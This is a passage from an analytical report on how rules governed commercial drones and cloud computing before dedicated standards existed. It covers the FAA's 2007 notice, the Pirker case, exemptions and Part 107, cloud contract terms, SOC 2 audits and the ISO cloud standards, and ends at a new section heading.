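In 2010 an American photographer could legally fly a small camera drone over a field for fun, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered the same flight illegal if a client paid for the pictures. No regulation mentioned drones. As with medical software, an old legal definition covered the new product. The FAA's powers come largely from a 1958 statute that applies to any "aircraft". Most of the detailed rules under it assume that someone is on board, and they require a pilot's licence, an airworthiness certificate and papers carried in the aircraft.

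For decades the FAA left small unmanned aircraft alone. In June 1981 it issued Advisory Circular 91-57, a short set of voluntary safety suggestions for people who flew model aeroplanes. The FAA asked them to stay below 400 feet, avoid noise-sensitive places such as schools and hospitals, and keep away from spectators until they had tested the aircraft. The circular did not define a model aircraft, and some businesses took it as permission for paid work.

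The FAA rejected that reading in its February 2007 policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. The notice sorted unmanned aircraft by who flew them and why. Government bodies needed a certificate of waiver or authorization. Hobbyists could keep relying on the circular. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA was issuing only experimental ones, which allowed research, crew training and market surveys but not flying for hire. It had issued five. The agency presented the notice as a clarification of current policy and invited feedback only after issuing it.

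Operators therefore had no legal way to do ordinary paid work with drones. Marshall (2016), in *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been*, considers the notice the main reason the FAA had to write a rule, because the notice ended small commercial operations and caused an outcry. In the notice, the FAA had said it was studying a separate category for small, slow aircraft flown within the operator's sight, but that category took nine more years.

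### The Pirker case

The FAA's test case was against Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot. It went to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and also hears appeals against FAA penalties. According to the NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the FAA alleged that Pirker flew a small Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia on 17 October 2011 for a client who paid for pictures of the campus. The FAA said he flew at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with traffic in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge.

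In June 2013 the FAA assessed a $10,000 penalty against Pirker under section 91.13(a) of its regulations, an old rule that forbids operating an aircraft "in a careless or reckless manner" that endangers life or property. It did not charge him with breaching the 2007 notice.

Pirker replied that his Zephyr was a model aircraft, which the regulations did not cover. On 6 March 2014 administrative law judge Patrick Geraghty agreed and dismissed the penalty. He reasoned that the FAA had itself treated models as a separate class, and that under its argument anyone who threw a paper aeroplane would be operating an aircraft. He also found that the FAA could not rely on the circular or the notice, since neither was a regulation. Many drone operators took the decision to mean that they could fly as they liked. The FAA appealed at once, which suspended the ruling.

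Pirker's lawyers argued in Kramer Levin's *Respondent's Reply Brief* (2014) that the FAA was improperly enforcing a non-binding policy statement. The NTSB avoided that argument and, in November 2014, reversed the judge based only on the wording of the law. The statute defines an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air, and the 1958 version covered devices "hereafter invented". The Board conceded that the definitions were "as broad as they are clear" and applied them anyway. In its view, models were still aircraft even if the FAA used its enforcement discretion not to pursue the people who flew them. The Board added that the 2007 notice did not settle the matter, and it sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker's flying had been reckless.

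That hearing never took place. Both sides settled on 16 January 2015, partly because a ruling was still a long way off, according to Thompson Coburn's *FAA settles trail blazing drone case for $1,100*. Pirker paid $1,100 and, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported, admitted no guilt.

The case confirmed the FAA's power over drones but left open whether the notice bound anybody. A hobbyist who flew at a pedestrian would have been just as liable as Pirker, because section 91.13(a) does not depend on payment. Critics had a serious procedural objection to the commercial ban. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider comments before it imposes a new obligation, and the FAA had done neither. The FAA had also emailed Texas EquuSearch, a volunteer group that used drones to look for missing people, to say that its flights were illegal. In July 2014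 a federal appeals court dismissed the group's challenge without deciding the procedural question, because the email had no legal consequences. The group therefore lost its case but could ignore the email.

After the Pirker decision, the FAA did not need the notice. If a drone is an aircraft, a paid flight without an airworthiness certificate breaches the ordinary regulations, however carefully the pilot flies. The agency used this reasoning in October 2015 to propose a $1.9 million penalty against SkyPan, an aerial photography company, over 65 flights in New York and Chicago. SkyPan settled for $200,000 in January 2017. The notice therefore served mainly as a warning of how the FAA would read older law. The FDA's guidance on apps worked in much the same way, but the FDA used it to leave most products alone, while the FAA used its notice to forbid a whole line of business.

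### Permission for one operator at a time

The FAA knew it needed a proper rule. In 2008 it set up a committee of twenty members from industry, universities and government, which delivered recommendations in April 2009, but the FAA did not publish a proposed rule until February 2015. Marshall attributes the delay more to the general process of American rulemaking than to any dispute about drones. Every federal agency with an interest may object to a draft, many statutes and executive orders each require a separate analysis, and the White House budget office must approve the text before the public sees it.

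In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress told the agency to bring drones into the national airspace and to write a rule for small ones. Section 333 of the Act provided a quicker route by letting the Secretary of Transportation decide that particular drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, given their size, weight, speed and place of operation. Operators could petition for an exemption on that basis, describing the work they planned and how they would limit the danger to other aircraft and to people below.

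The FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television companies on 25 September 2014, about four months after they applied. By early January 2015 it had received more than 200 petitions and granted little more than a dozen. It then began to issue short approvals that copied the reasoning of earlier ones, and it gave exemption holders a standing permission to fly at low altitude away from airports, so they no longer needed approval for each location. By 29 August 2016 more than 5,000 commercial operators had exemptions, according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Thousands of firms held exemptions on nearly the same terms, so the exemptions had in effect become a general rule that required an application.

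The general rule, Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, took effect that same day in August. It applies to drones under 55 pounds and requires no petition for most commercial work. The two sets of conditions compare as follows.

| Condition | Typical Section 333 exemption | Part 107 as issued in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Licence for manned aircraft | New remote pilot certificate, earned by passing a knowledge test |
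| Second person watching the drone | Required | Optional |
| Distance from the pilot | Within sight | Within sight |
| Time of day | Daylight | Daylight, and twilight with lights |
| Maximum height | 200 feet under the standing permission, 400 feet from March 2016 | 400 feet, with an allowance near tall structures |
| People not involved | Usually 500 feet away | No flight directly over them |
| Duration | Usually two years | Indefinite |
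| Reports to the FAA | Accidents, incidents and malfunctions | Serious injury, loss of consciousness or certain property damage |

The pilot's licence was the oddest exemption condition. Congress had let the FAA waive certification for the aircraft but not for the pilot, so a roof inspector with a three-pound drone had to learn to fly an aeroplane first, while an airline captain who had never touched a drone already held the necessary licence. The condition came from a gap in the FAA's powers and had little to do with the hazard. Only a new regulation could create a more suitable certificate.

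Experience with the exemptions could have influenced only the last stage of Part 107, between the proposal and the final rule. The FAA published its proposal five months after the first exemptions, and by then it had been working from the 2009 committee's recommendations for years. The exemptions and the rule both required daylight flying within the pilot's sight because both came from the same cautious thinking. Between the proposal and the final rule, the height limit fell from 500 feet to 400, the figure in the 1981 circular and, by then, in the standing permission.

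### Who complied, and how anyone would know

Many people flew drones commercially without an exemption. Aviation lawyers wrote in 2014 that numerous operators were openly defying the ban and that the FAA had sent many letters telling them to stop. Nobody counted these flights, but later registrations give a rough idea of how much demand the exemptions had missed. By October 2017, fourteen months after Part 107 took effect, owners had registered about 99,500 drones for commercial use, according to GAO. Many belonged to newcomers, and one firm may own dozens, but it would be surprising if so large a trade had grown from 5,000 lawful operators in little over a year.

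The risk of punishment was small. Between June 2007 and May 2018 the FAA recorded 420 cases of counselling, on-the-spot correction or similar informal action against drone users, 49 warnings or letters of correction, and 49 legal enforcement actions, 46 of them fines. These figures cover hobbyists as well as businesses, and the agency put the national fleet at around 1.2 million at the time. Jim Williams, a former head of the FAA's drone office, called enforcement "a last resort" in an interview that Marshall quotes. Officials told GAO that they had few staff for enforcement and that pilots were hard to find. Firms with reputations to protect or large clients had more reason to comply, partly because insurers were starting to exclude drones from ordinary liability policies.

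In December 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that even when operators did apply for exemptions, the FAA granted them without verifying that the operators met or even understood the conditions. The FAA's safety inspectors had received little training or guidance on drones. The NHS app library failed because of the same weakness, as its reviewers had relied on what developers declared.

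Safety data were thin. Exemption holders had to report accidents, incidents and malfunctions, and between March 2015 and August 2017 they reported 98 events that damaged the drone and one that injured a person. FAA officials told GAO they could not be sure that operators had reported everything. By May 2018 the agency had confirmed only two accidents under Part 107. The drop from 98 to two is very weak evidence that safety improved, because the new rule no longer required operators to report damage to the drone itself.

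The drone numbers that newspapers reported were counts of sightings, mostly by pilots of manned aircraft who thought they had seen a drone too close. The FAA logged 233 in 2014, 1,218 in 2015, 1,840 in 2016 and 2,185 in 2017. Drones are hard to identify from a moving cockpit, radar seldom detects them, and the FAA generally did not investigate the reports. Some of the drones may have been flying lawfully. In several cases where pilots reported hitting a drone, investigators found that the aircraft had hit a bird or something else, or had suffered a structural failure.

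Two groups analysed largely the same batch of reports and got very different results. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, looked for terms such as "near miss" in the text and found that about 4 percent of the reports described one. Researchers at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone also counted any drone within 500 feet and any case where the pilot took evasive action, and found close encounters in about 36 percent. Britain handled such reports better, because a panel of experienced pilots and controllers examined each near miss and graded the risk.

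Drones did pose some danger. In September 2017 one hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island and slightly damaged it. The operator was a hobbyist who had let the drone fly far out of sight, so no commercial exemption or certificate would have applied. GAO mainly criticized how the FAA managed risk. The agency had fully followed two of the five principles in its own risk management policy and partly followed the other three, and it had not consistently estimated how severe or likely the hazards were. Sometimes it lacked the data and used expert judgment instead, which its policy allowed. The rules may well have been about right, but the FAA could not have shown that from its records.

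### Clubs, standards committees and cities

The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyist organisation founded in 1936, publishes a safety code for its members, and its clubs support it with fields, instructors and social pressure. Congress gave such codes legal weight in Section 336 of the 2012 Act, which barred the FAA from writing new rules for a model aircraft if, among other conditions, the owner flew it purely for recreation, within sight, and according to the safety guidelines of a nationwide community organisation.

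This suited people who had built their own aircraft and joined a club better than it suited buyers of ready-made quadcopters, many of whom had never heard of the Academy. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring recreational owners to register. One of them, John Taylor, sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court held that section 336 forbade the requirement. Congress restored registration that December and repealed section 336 the following year. Recreational flyers must still follow a community organisation's guidelines, but the FAA can now regulate these flyers as well. The code had worked well enough for the members who wrote it, but it was a mistake to exempt a much larger population on that basis.

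Formal standards for drones existed before Part 107. ASTM International set up a committee on unmanned aircraft, F38, in 2003 and published a specification for the design and construction of small drones in 2014. By a strict definition, that ended the period before standards, but it made no practical difference to a commercial photographer, because meeting the specification did not give anyone permission to fly. Part 107 did not rely on the specification either, since it required no airworthiness certificate for small drones.

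ASTM's standards began to matter once the FAA accepted them as evidence. Part 107 prohibited flight over uninvolved people, and waiver applicants had to show that a falling drone would not badly hurt anyone. ASTM published a test specification for drone parachutes in 2018. In June 2019 the FAA granted a waiver to Hensel Phelps, a construction company, based on tests to that specification, so other applicants could follow the same method instead of inventing their own. A 2021 rule then required most drones to broadcast their identity and position, and left it to manufacturers to propose how. The FAA accepted an ASTM standard as one means of compliance in August 2022, but had to delay enforcement until March 2024 because too little of the equipment was on sale.

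States and cities had meanwhile written their own drone laws, many of them about privacy. In December 2015 the FAA published a nonbinding fact sheet on how to keep such laws consistent with federal rules. A year later Newton, a suburb of Boston, passed an ordinance that required drone owners to register with the city. It also banned flights beyond the operator's sight, flights over city property without the city's permission, and flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission. Michael Singer, a doctor who lived in Newton and held an FAA drone certificate, sued the city.

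In *Singer v. Newton* (2017) a federal district judge struck down all four provisions that Singer had challenged. The judge did not accept that federal law excludes every local drone rule, but found that these provisions conflicted with it. Part 107 keeps drones below 400 feet, and Newton banned them below 400 feet unless the landowner agreed, which left hardly anywhere to fly. City registration and the line-of-sight ban conflicted with decisions the FAA had already made. The unchallenged parts of the ordinance stayed in force, and the city dropped its appeal. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, but after this one cities could expect to have more freedom to control where drones take off or what their cameras record than to control the air. The altitude conflict depended on Part 107, and a few years earlier the judge would have had far less federal law to compare the ordinance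 with.

### Australia's earlier start

Australia has regulated commercial drones since 2002, which was unusually early according to GAO's survey of ten foreign systems. France followed in 2012. An Australian business needed a certificate from the aviation regulator, and its pilots needed a qualification. These requirements were burdensome and, like the American exemptions, meant getting approval before flying. But a business knew what to apply for, and paid flying was lawful in Australia throughout the years when American photographers had to consider the 2007 notice.

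Early rules can also make early mistakes hard to correct, as Collingridge feared. Australia seems to have avoided this. In September 2016, a month after Part 107 took effect, it stopped requiring a certificate for commercial drones under 2 kilograms (4.4 pounds). Operators only had to notify the regulator and follow set conditions, including flying in daylight, within sight, below about 393 feet and away from crowds. The United States and Australia adopted similar rules for small drones within weeks of each other.

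GAO compared what the rules required, not how many accidents followed, so its comparison offers no evidence that Australians were safer. An early rule also didn't make offenders easier to catch. Australian officials told GAO that they were still trying to get state police to supply evidence of violations.

### Beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 ended the interim period for a photographer working over a field. The period continued for firms that wanted to deliver parcels or inspect a hundred miles of pipeline, because the rule requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. A drone has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft, so the pilot on the ground must do so. A pilot who cannot see the drone needs some other way to avoid a collision, and in 2016 there was no agreed technical substitute for sight.

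The FAA could waive this limit and most others for an applicant who showed that the flight would be safe. By October 2016, weeks after the rule took effect, it had received 912 waiver requests and approved 23. Many of the others were probably still waiting for a decision, so the figures show how quickly requests exceeded what the staff could handle, not how often the FAA refused them. By 10 May 2018 the agency had issued 1,784 waivers, 1,598 of them for flying at night. Since about nine in ten waivers were for the same thing, the general rule was probably too strict on that point. The FAA changed it in 2021, and pilots can now fly at night without a waiver if they have the training and the drone has suitable lights.

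In 2018 the FAA expected to issue a rule in late 2020 for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Instead, it ran trials with the railway company BNSF and others, and then the Integration Pilot Program, which ran from 2017 to 2020, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A successor program called BEYOND ended its first phase in 2025. The FAA has since begun a second phase, which covers airports, controlled airspace and flights across borders, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026).

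Applicants found the case-by-case process difficult. GAO's *Drones* (2023) reports that more than half of the 15 industry groups interviewed said the FAA had not made clear what it wanted in a request for advanced operations. Some had faced long reviews or received conflicting answers from different offices. These groups had a stake in the outcome, but the FAA acknowledged that the process was complex and agreed to improve its guidance.

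The FAA has approved more since then. Its *Drone Normalization* (2026) lists exemptions for flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2023 and a seventh drone company with an air carrier certificate by 2025. The agency has begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers faster, but it still approves one operator at a time. In November 2026, it cleared Skyways to fly its V2 drone beyond the pilot's sight from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

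A general rule, Part 108, is close. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose it and another 16 to issue the final version. The FAA missed the first deadline by almost a year, publishing its proposal on 7 August 2025. The proposal would replace many individual waivers with standing permissions, and manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards the FAA has accepted. This would give bodies like ASTM a much larger part than they had in 2016. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline.

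The main dispute is about who gives way. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport, and flights in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Some older light aircraft have no equipment to broadcast their position, and their pilots cannot easily avoid a small drone they may never see. The FAA argues that airspace rules should stop accommodating the least equipped users. In January 2026 it reopened the public comment period on this question alone. Ryan adds that GAO has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for how manned and unmanned aircraft will communicate and avoid each other.

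## What governed cloud computing before its security standards?

Nobody needed a government's permission to start a cloud service. The FDA could treat a program as a medical device and the FAA could treat a drone as an aircraft, but no existing statute made renting out computers a licensed activity. Data protection law and banking rules applied to some customers and some kinds of data. Otherwise, a customer's rights against a provider came mostly from a contract the provider had written.

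### Terms that nobody negotiated

Bradshaw, Millard and Walden (2011), in *The Terms They Are A-Changin'*, examined 31 sets of these terms from 27 providers. Their work was part of the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which Microsoft funded but did not direct. In January 2010 they collected the standard terms offered to customers in Britain and the rest of the European Union, and that summer they checked their quotations and looked for changes. The services ranged from Amazon's rented servers to Dropbox and Google Docs. The survey covers only terms that anyone could accept online, often with a credit card, and records the rights providers claimed, not how they behaved.

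Most providers refused responsibility for the data they stored. Amazon's agreement gave the customer "sole responsibility for adequate security, protection and backup" and excluded any liability for unauthorized access, corruption, deletion or loss. Amazon advised customers to encrypt their data, which helped protect it in storage, but customers had to decrypt it before Amazon's machines could process it. Some providers also told customers to keep a separate backup. Dissent (2010), in *Article*, a post on a data-breach blog, quotes researchers' remark that storage firms such as ADrive and Apple required this of people who were already using the service as their separate backup.

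Providers' promises about reliability had exceptions and offered limited compensation. ElasticHosts promised 100 percent availability, but did not count maintenance announced a day ahead, failures by its own suppliers or attacks by outsiders. Every service level agreement in the survey paid compensation as credit against future bills, usually with a cap such as one month's charges. Under such a cap, a shop paying $500 a month that lost $40,000 in sales during an outage would get at most $500 off its next bills, and nothing if it left the provider. All the American providers firmly excluded liability for damage arising from use of the service. Providers that could not exclude liability altogether often capped it at what the customer had paid over a short period, so users of a free service could claim nothing.

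The terms could also change after the customer had agreed to them. Teacher Stern's *Cloud Computing* (2011), a law firm's summary of the project's longer paper, reports that 13 providers reserved the right to vary the contract by posting a new version on their website, with no duty to tell customers. Eight of the 31 contracts did not mention variation. Few providers marked their changes, and only about half gave a revision date, so customers who wanted to know what had changed had to save old copies and compare them.

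A customer who wanted to sue often had to do so abroad. Fifteen of the 31 contracts specified the law of an American state, usually California, and usually required the customer to sue in that state's courts. Eight specified English law, either for all customers or only for British or European ones. Some providers also shortened the time for bringing a claim, to two years at IBM, one at Apple and six months at ADrive. European consumer law makes many such clauses void against private individuals, but a consumer with a valid claim still had to recover money from a company on another continent.

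Some providers promised to keep a departing customer's data for a set time so that the customer could retrieve it, others reserved the right to delete it at once, and others did neither. Few promised to delete it. According to Teacher Stern, the researchers mentioned only one provider that specifically promised deletion to protect the customer's security and privacy.

Bradshaw and colleagues thought these terms less shocking in context. Many providers were American, and American law is more tolerant of exclusion clauses. Many had also started as web hosts or internet providers, businesses that had always used broad disclaimers. Salesforce, which was used to long relationships with business customers, accepted more liability than most. Teacher Stern hoped that customers would study competing terms and "vote with their feet", but Bakos and colleagues found in 2014 that only about one online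 shopper in 500 opened a software licence for even a second. Business buyers may be more careful, but providers had little reason to improve clauses that almost no customer had seen.

### Who got better terms

*Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), from the same project, draws on interviews with providers, customers, law firms and others in the market about what happened when customers asked to change their contracts. Customers and providers argued most about liability, service levels, data protection and security, termination and the difficulty of leaving, changes to the service without the customer's consent, and intellectual property. Most of these had been weak points in the 2010 contracts.

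Governments and financial institutions had the power to demand better terms. Specialist providers and new entrants were the most willing to agree, because fairer contracts helped them compete with bigger providers. *Days of 'one-size-fits-all' cloud contracts are numbered, report finds* (2012), the university's announcement of the study, adds that small and medium-sized firms often lacked the bargaining power to change their contracts. Customers in regulated industries had an extra argument, since they might have to show regulators that they were complying with the law. Older sector law could therefore affect a provider's contract through the customer.

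Providers replied that customers wanted both the cheapest service and the strongest guarantees. The complaint had some merit, because a provider that sells the same service to thousands of customers at a low price cannot easily insure each of them against lost business. Walden warned that forcing providers to accept more liability while keeping prices low might hold the market back. The researchers expected terms to improve anyway, as concessions to large customers spread to smaller ones and consumer regulation affected contracts more widely.

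The project's later survey, which covered the standard terms of 40 services in 2019, gives some idea of whether that happened. The chapter *Standard Contracts for Cloud Services* reports the results. Its abstract, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Clouds* (2021), compares them with surveys from 2010, 2013 and 2015 and identifies changes in governing law, choice of court, warranties and liability. Providers had begun to write separate terms for American and European customers, and for businesses and consumers, and their terms had moved closer to European consumer law.

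These changes follow legal boundaries, which suggests that regulation improved the standard form more than bargaining did. In Britain, for example, CIO's *UK consumer protection regulator identifies unfair cloud services terms* reports that the competition authority told cloud providers not to exclude liability for failing to use reasonable skill and care. The authority also objected to the common practice of excluding liability "to the extent permitted by law", because ordinary consumers cannot tell what the phrase means. It relied on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers services of every kind. A companion survey of 40 cloud privacy policies found changes that appeared to respond to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

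Business customers had less help from legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing Evolving Contracting Practices* (2014), a law firm's note, still described standard cloud terms as largely non-negotiable. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, surveyed its clients and partner organizations for its *Cloud Survey 2019* (2019). Eighty-seven percent of respondents agreed that liability caps were usually twelve months' fees, with higher caps for data security incidents, and 85 percent said that contracts generally excluded consequential losses such as missed sales. A cap of a year's fees is better for customers than the single month typical in 2010. But the 2010 figure comes from click-through contracts and the later one from people who often negotiate contracts professionally, so the comparison may overstate the improvement.

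### How an accounting report became a badge

Since the contracts promised little, buyers looked for evidence of what providers did. The report they most often received, SAS 70, was designed for financial audits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced it in 1993 for companies that outsourced work affecting their accounts, such as payroll. An auditor examined the payroll firm once, and all its customers' auditors could rely on the report instead of each visiting the firm. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many companies added a SAS 70 report to their supplier checklists.

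Cloud firms and data centres then found that the report helped them sell. Prospective customers worried most about security, according to ISACA, and a SAS 70 report seemed to address that worry. Auditors intended the report only for existing customers and those customers' auditors, so a prospective customer might see the report advertised but not the report itself.

Some companies exaggerated what their audits showed. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported in 2010 that Sabrix, a tax software company, described itself as "certified and trusted" because of its audit. NetSuite, which sells accounting software online, told customers that its "certification" meant their data was always backed up and its service would be reliable "now and in the future", although auditors do not vouch for the future. NetSuite changed the wording after CFO asked about it.

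Chuck Landes, an AICPA vice president, told the magazine that when a company called itself SAS 70 certified, "I have no idea what that means". Dan Schroeder, who chaired the institute's technology committee, called the marketing "grossly over the top". Both had a professional stake in this, because auditors feared being sued over failures in systems they had never examined. Jim Reavis, who ran the Cloud Security Alliance, thought auditors were partly complicit. Schroeder often received requests for SAS 70 audits of products that had no effect on customers' financial accounts, such as human resources software, and some vendors found auditors willing to do them.

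Gartner's criticism that July, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security* (2010), made the problem widely known. Gartner advised buyers to ask for other evidence too, including ISO certificates, standard questionnaires and visits by their own assessors. It predicted that by 2012 no cloud customer would accept SAS 70 alone as proof of security.

Customers began asking providers which security standard their SAS 70 audit had used. Chris Schellman, whose firm sold the audits, objected in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* that the question made no sense. Audits were supposed to fit the needs of each provider and its customers, and he considered this flexibility a strength. Peak 10, a data centre company, likewise said it tailored its controls instead of working from an outside list. Schellman was right about the audit's original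 purpose. An accountant checking a payroll firm knows which controls matter and can notice a missing one, but a buyer choosing between two data centres usually cannot, and two custom lists are hard to compare.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

In 2011 the AICPA split the old report into several. SOC 1 kept its financial purpose. SOC 2 covers up to five subjects: security, availability, correct processing of data, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 is a short version of SOC 2 that a company may publish.

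For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its own system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is fair. The controls must satisfy criteria published by the AICPA, such as restricting access to authorized people. An independent accounting firm, which the company hires and pays, then forms an opinion on the description and the controls.

Like SAS 70, SOC 2 has Type I reports, which concern a single date, and Type II reports, which cover a period, usually between three months and a year. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within 24 hours. For Type I, the auditor judges whether the company's procedure would achieve that. For Type II, the auditor takes a sample of the people who left and checks when their accounts closed. The Type II report lists the tests and any exceptions, so a customer can see, for example, that two of 25 accounts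 stayed open for a week.

Published criteria are the main improvement on SAS 70, since a company can no longer leave out access control because it would look bad. It still writes its own controls. Another company might allow itself three days to close an account and also receive a favourable opinion, if the auditor considers that adequate. Only security is compulsory, so a SOC 2 report may not cover privacy at all. A company may also exclude its suppliers' controls. The report normally lists what customers must do themselves, but someone who only checks that the report exists can easily miss this.

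SOC 2 reports are evidence about past procedures, and a company can have a breach the day after receiving one. The reports also have no pass mark. If some criteria were not met, an auditor can issue a qualified opinion, and the company will still have a SOC 2 report. Schroeder expected companies to exaggerate the new reports as they had the old ones. Many now advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", although no such certificate exists.

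The quality of the audits is hard to judge. Accounting firms that perform them undergo a peer review every three years, which must cover at least one SOC 2 engagement. But the reports circulate privately, so outsiders cannot count how many contain serious exceptions or compare strict auditors with lenient ones. A company under pressure to produce a report before a sale has an incentive to choose a lenient auditor. Software firms have automated much of the evidence gathering, and some advertise that a start-up can be ready for its audit within weeks. Automation makes the reports affordable for small companies, but it may also encourage them to adopt template controls they have barely considered.

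### A public list and a public register

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group founded in 2008, tried to supply the list of controls that SAS 70 lacked. Its Cloud Controls Matrix, first published in 2010, is a spreadsheet of security measures for cloud services. It matches each measure to the corresponding requirements in other schemes, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the payment card industry's security rules, so a provider can prepare its evidence once and use it for several customers. A 2021 version has 197 controls in 17 groups, covering areas such as encryption, staff access and the separation of one customer from another.

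In 2011 the Alliance opened a free public register, called STAR, where providers could post their answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. This addressed a complaint that buyers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before learning anything. At the basic level, nobody checks the answers. The NHS app library also relied on declarations, with poor results, but its users never saw the declarations. On STAR, customers, competitors and consumer protection agencies can read any false answer a provider posts. In 2013 the Alliance added a higher level that required an outside audit.

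That year the Alliance also endorsed SOC 2. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report* (2013), it concluded that a Type II report would probably satisfy most cloud users if the auditor also applied the matrix. The Alliance had a stake in SOC 2. The AICPA was an affiliate member, and other members included Google and Microsoft, which needed such reports, and Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young, which sold them. Adding the matrix was still useful, because the AICPA had written its criteria for service companies in general and did not address many problems specific to shared computers.

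### From codes to ISO standards

Peter Mell's team at NIST had been revising its definition of cloud computing since before 2010, and the sixteenth version became final in September 2011. It gives cloud computing five characteristics: customers can get capacity without asking the provider's staff, reach it over a network, share a pool of machines, expand or shrink their use quickly, and pay for their use or at least have it measured. The definition also separates rented infrastructure, platforms for building programs and finished software. A service can meet the definition and still be badly insecure, but the definition helped people decide who was responsible for what. On rented infrastructure, the customer looks after the operating system and everything above it, while a provider of finished software looks after nearly everything. Government buyers needed such distinctions too, and FedRAMP,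 the US scheme for approving cloud services, began the same year.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27018, on personal data in public clouds, in 2014 and ISO/IEC 27017, on cloud security more broadly, in 2015. By then Amazon's rental service was eight or nine years old. Both standards extend ISO/IEC 27002, a general catalogue of security controls that descends from a British code of practice of the 1990s. Amazon had obtained a certificate under the related ISO/IEC 27001 in 2010, so the cloud always had some formal security standards, though at first none were written for it.

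Much of the new content addresses complaints from the years of improvised contracts. Under ISO/IEC 27018, a provider should tell customers about law enforcement requests where the law allows, have a policy for returning and deleting personal data, disclose the countries where it may be stored, and not use it for advertising without consent. ISO/IEC 27017 adds seven controls, including agreement between provider and customer on who is responsible for what, the return and removal of the customer's assets when the contract ends, and separation between customers on shared machines. Researchers had shown why that separation was necessary in 2009, when they placed hostile machines beside their targets on Amazon's servers.

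The earlier codes influenced these standards to different degrees. ISO/IEC 17788, the international vocabulary for cloud computing, kept NIST's definition almost intact but made the sharing of machines between customers a separate characteristic. The Cloud Security Alliance could contribute to drafts through a formal liaison with ISO's security committee, but its separate effect is harder to identify because its matrix borrowed from the ISO catalogue. The older instruments also stayed in use. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, SOC 2 appears mostly in contracts with American parties, while Europeans prefer ISO/IEC 27001.

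| Instrument | Who chooses the controls | Who checks them | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS 70 report | The provider | An accounting firm | Existing customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 report | The provider, to meet the AICPA's criteria | An accounting firm | Usually customers and prospects who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| STAR self-assessment | The Cloud Security Alliance | Nobody, apart from the provider | Anyone |
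| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with ISO/IEC 27017 | The provider, from a standard list, giving reasons for omissions | A certification body | Anyone can see the certificate, but the audit report is usually private |

### Nirvanix and Capital One

Nirvanix, a cloud storage company in San Diego, told its customers in September 2013 that it was closing and that they had about two weeks to remove their data. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 October and extended the deadline to the middle of that month. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 93 days over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed, so customers with large archives had to find faster connections or hurry to another provider, largely at their own expense.

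A better security audit would not have helped them, since a SOC 2 report on availability covers things like backups and spare capacity, not whether the company can pay its staff. A negotiated contract would have helped only a little, because bankruptcy law, the older law that applied, treats a customer's claim for damages as an unsecured debt, paid from whatever remains after secured lenders have taken their share. The customers who lost least were those with a second copy of their data elsewhere, as the standard contracts, though unfriendly to customers, had recommended.

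Capital One, an American bank, suffered a breach in 2019, when all the formal standards described above were in place. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found a badly configured firewall that the bank was running on Amazon's cloud. She used it to obtain temporary credentials from an internal Amazon service. The bank had given the firewall's role too much access, so those credentials let her copy files from the bank's storage. The files held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Amazon maintained that its systems had worked as designed, and most commentators agreed that the configuration was the bank's job.

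The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. It relied on information security guidelines for banks from 2001, five years before Amazon rented out its first server. The guidelines require a bank to assess and control its risks, whoever owns the computers, and the regulator found that Capital One had not assessed the risks effectively before moving major operations to the cloud. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle lawsuits by customers, some of whom had also sued Amazon. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022 under wire fraud law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

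Amazon paid no regulatory fine, although critics, including two US senators, argued that it should have made the internal service harder to exploit. In November 2019 Amazon released a version that blocked such attacks much better, but let customers decide whether to require it.

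## Can a government's purchasing terms do the work of a standard?

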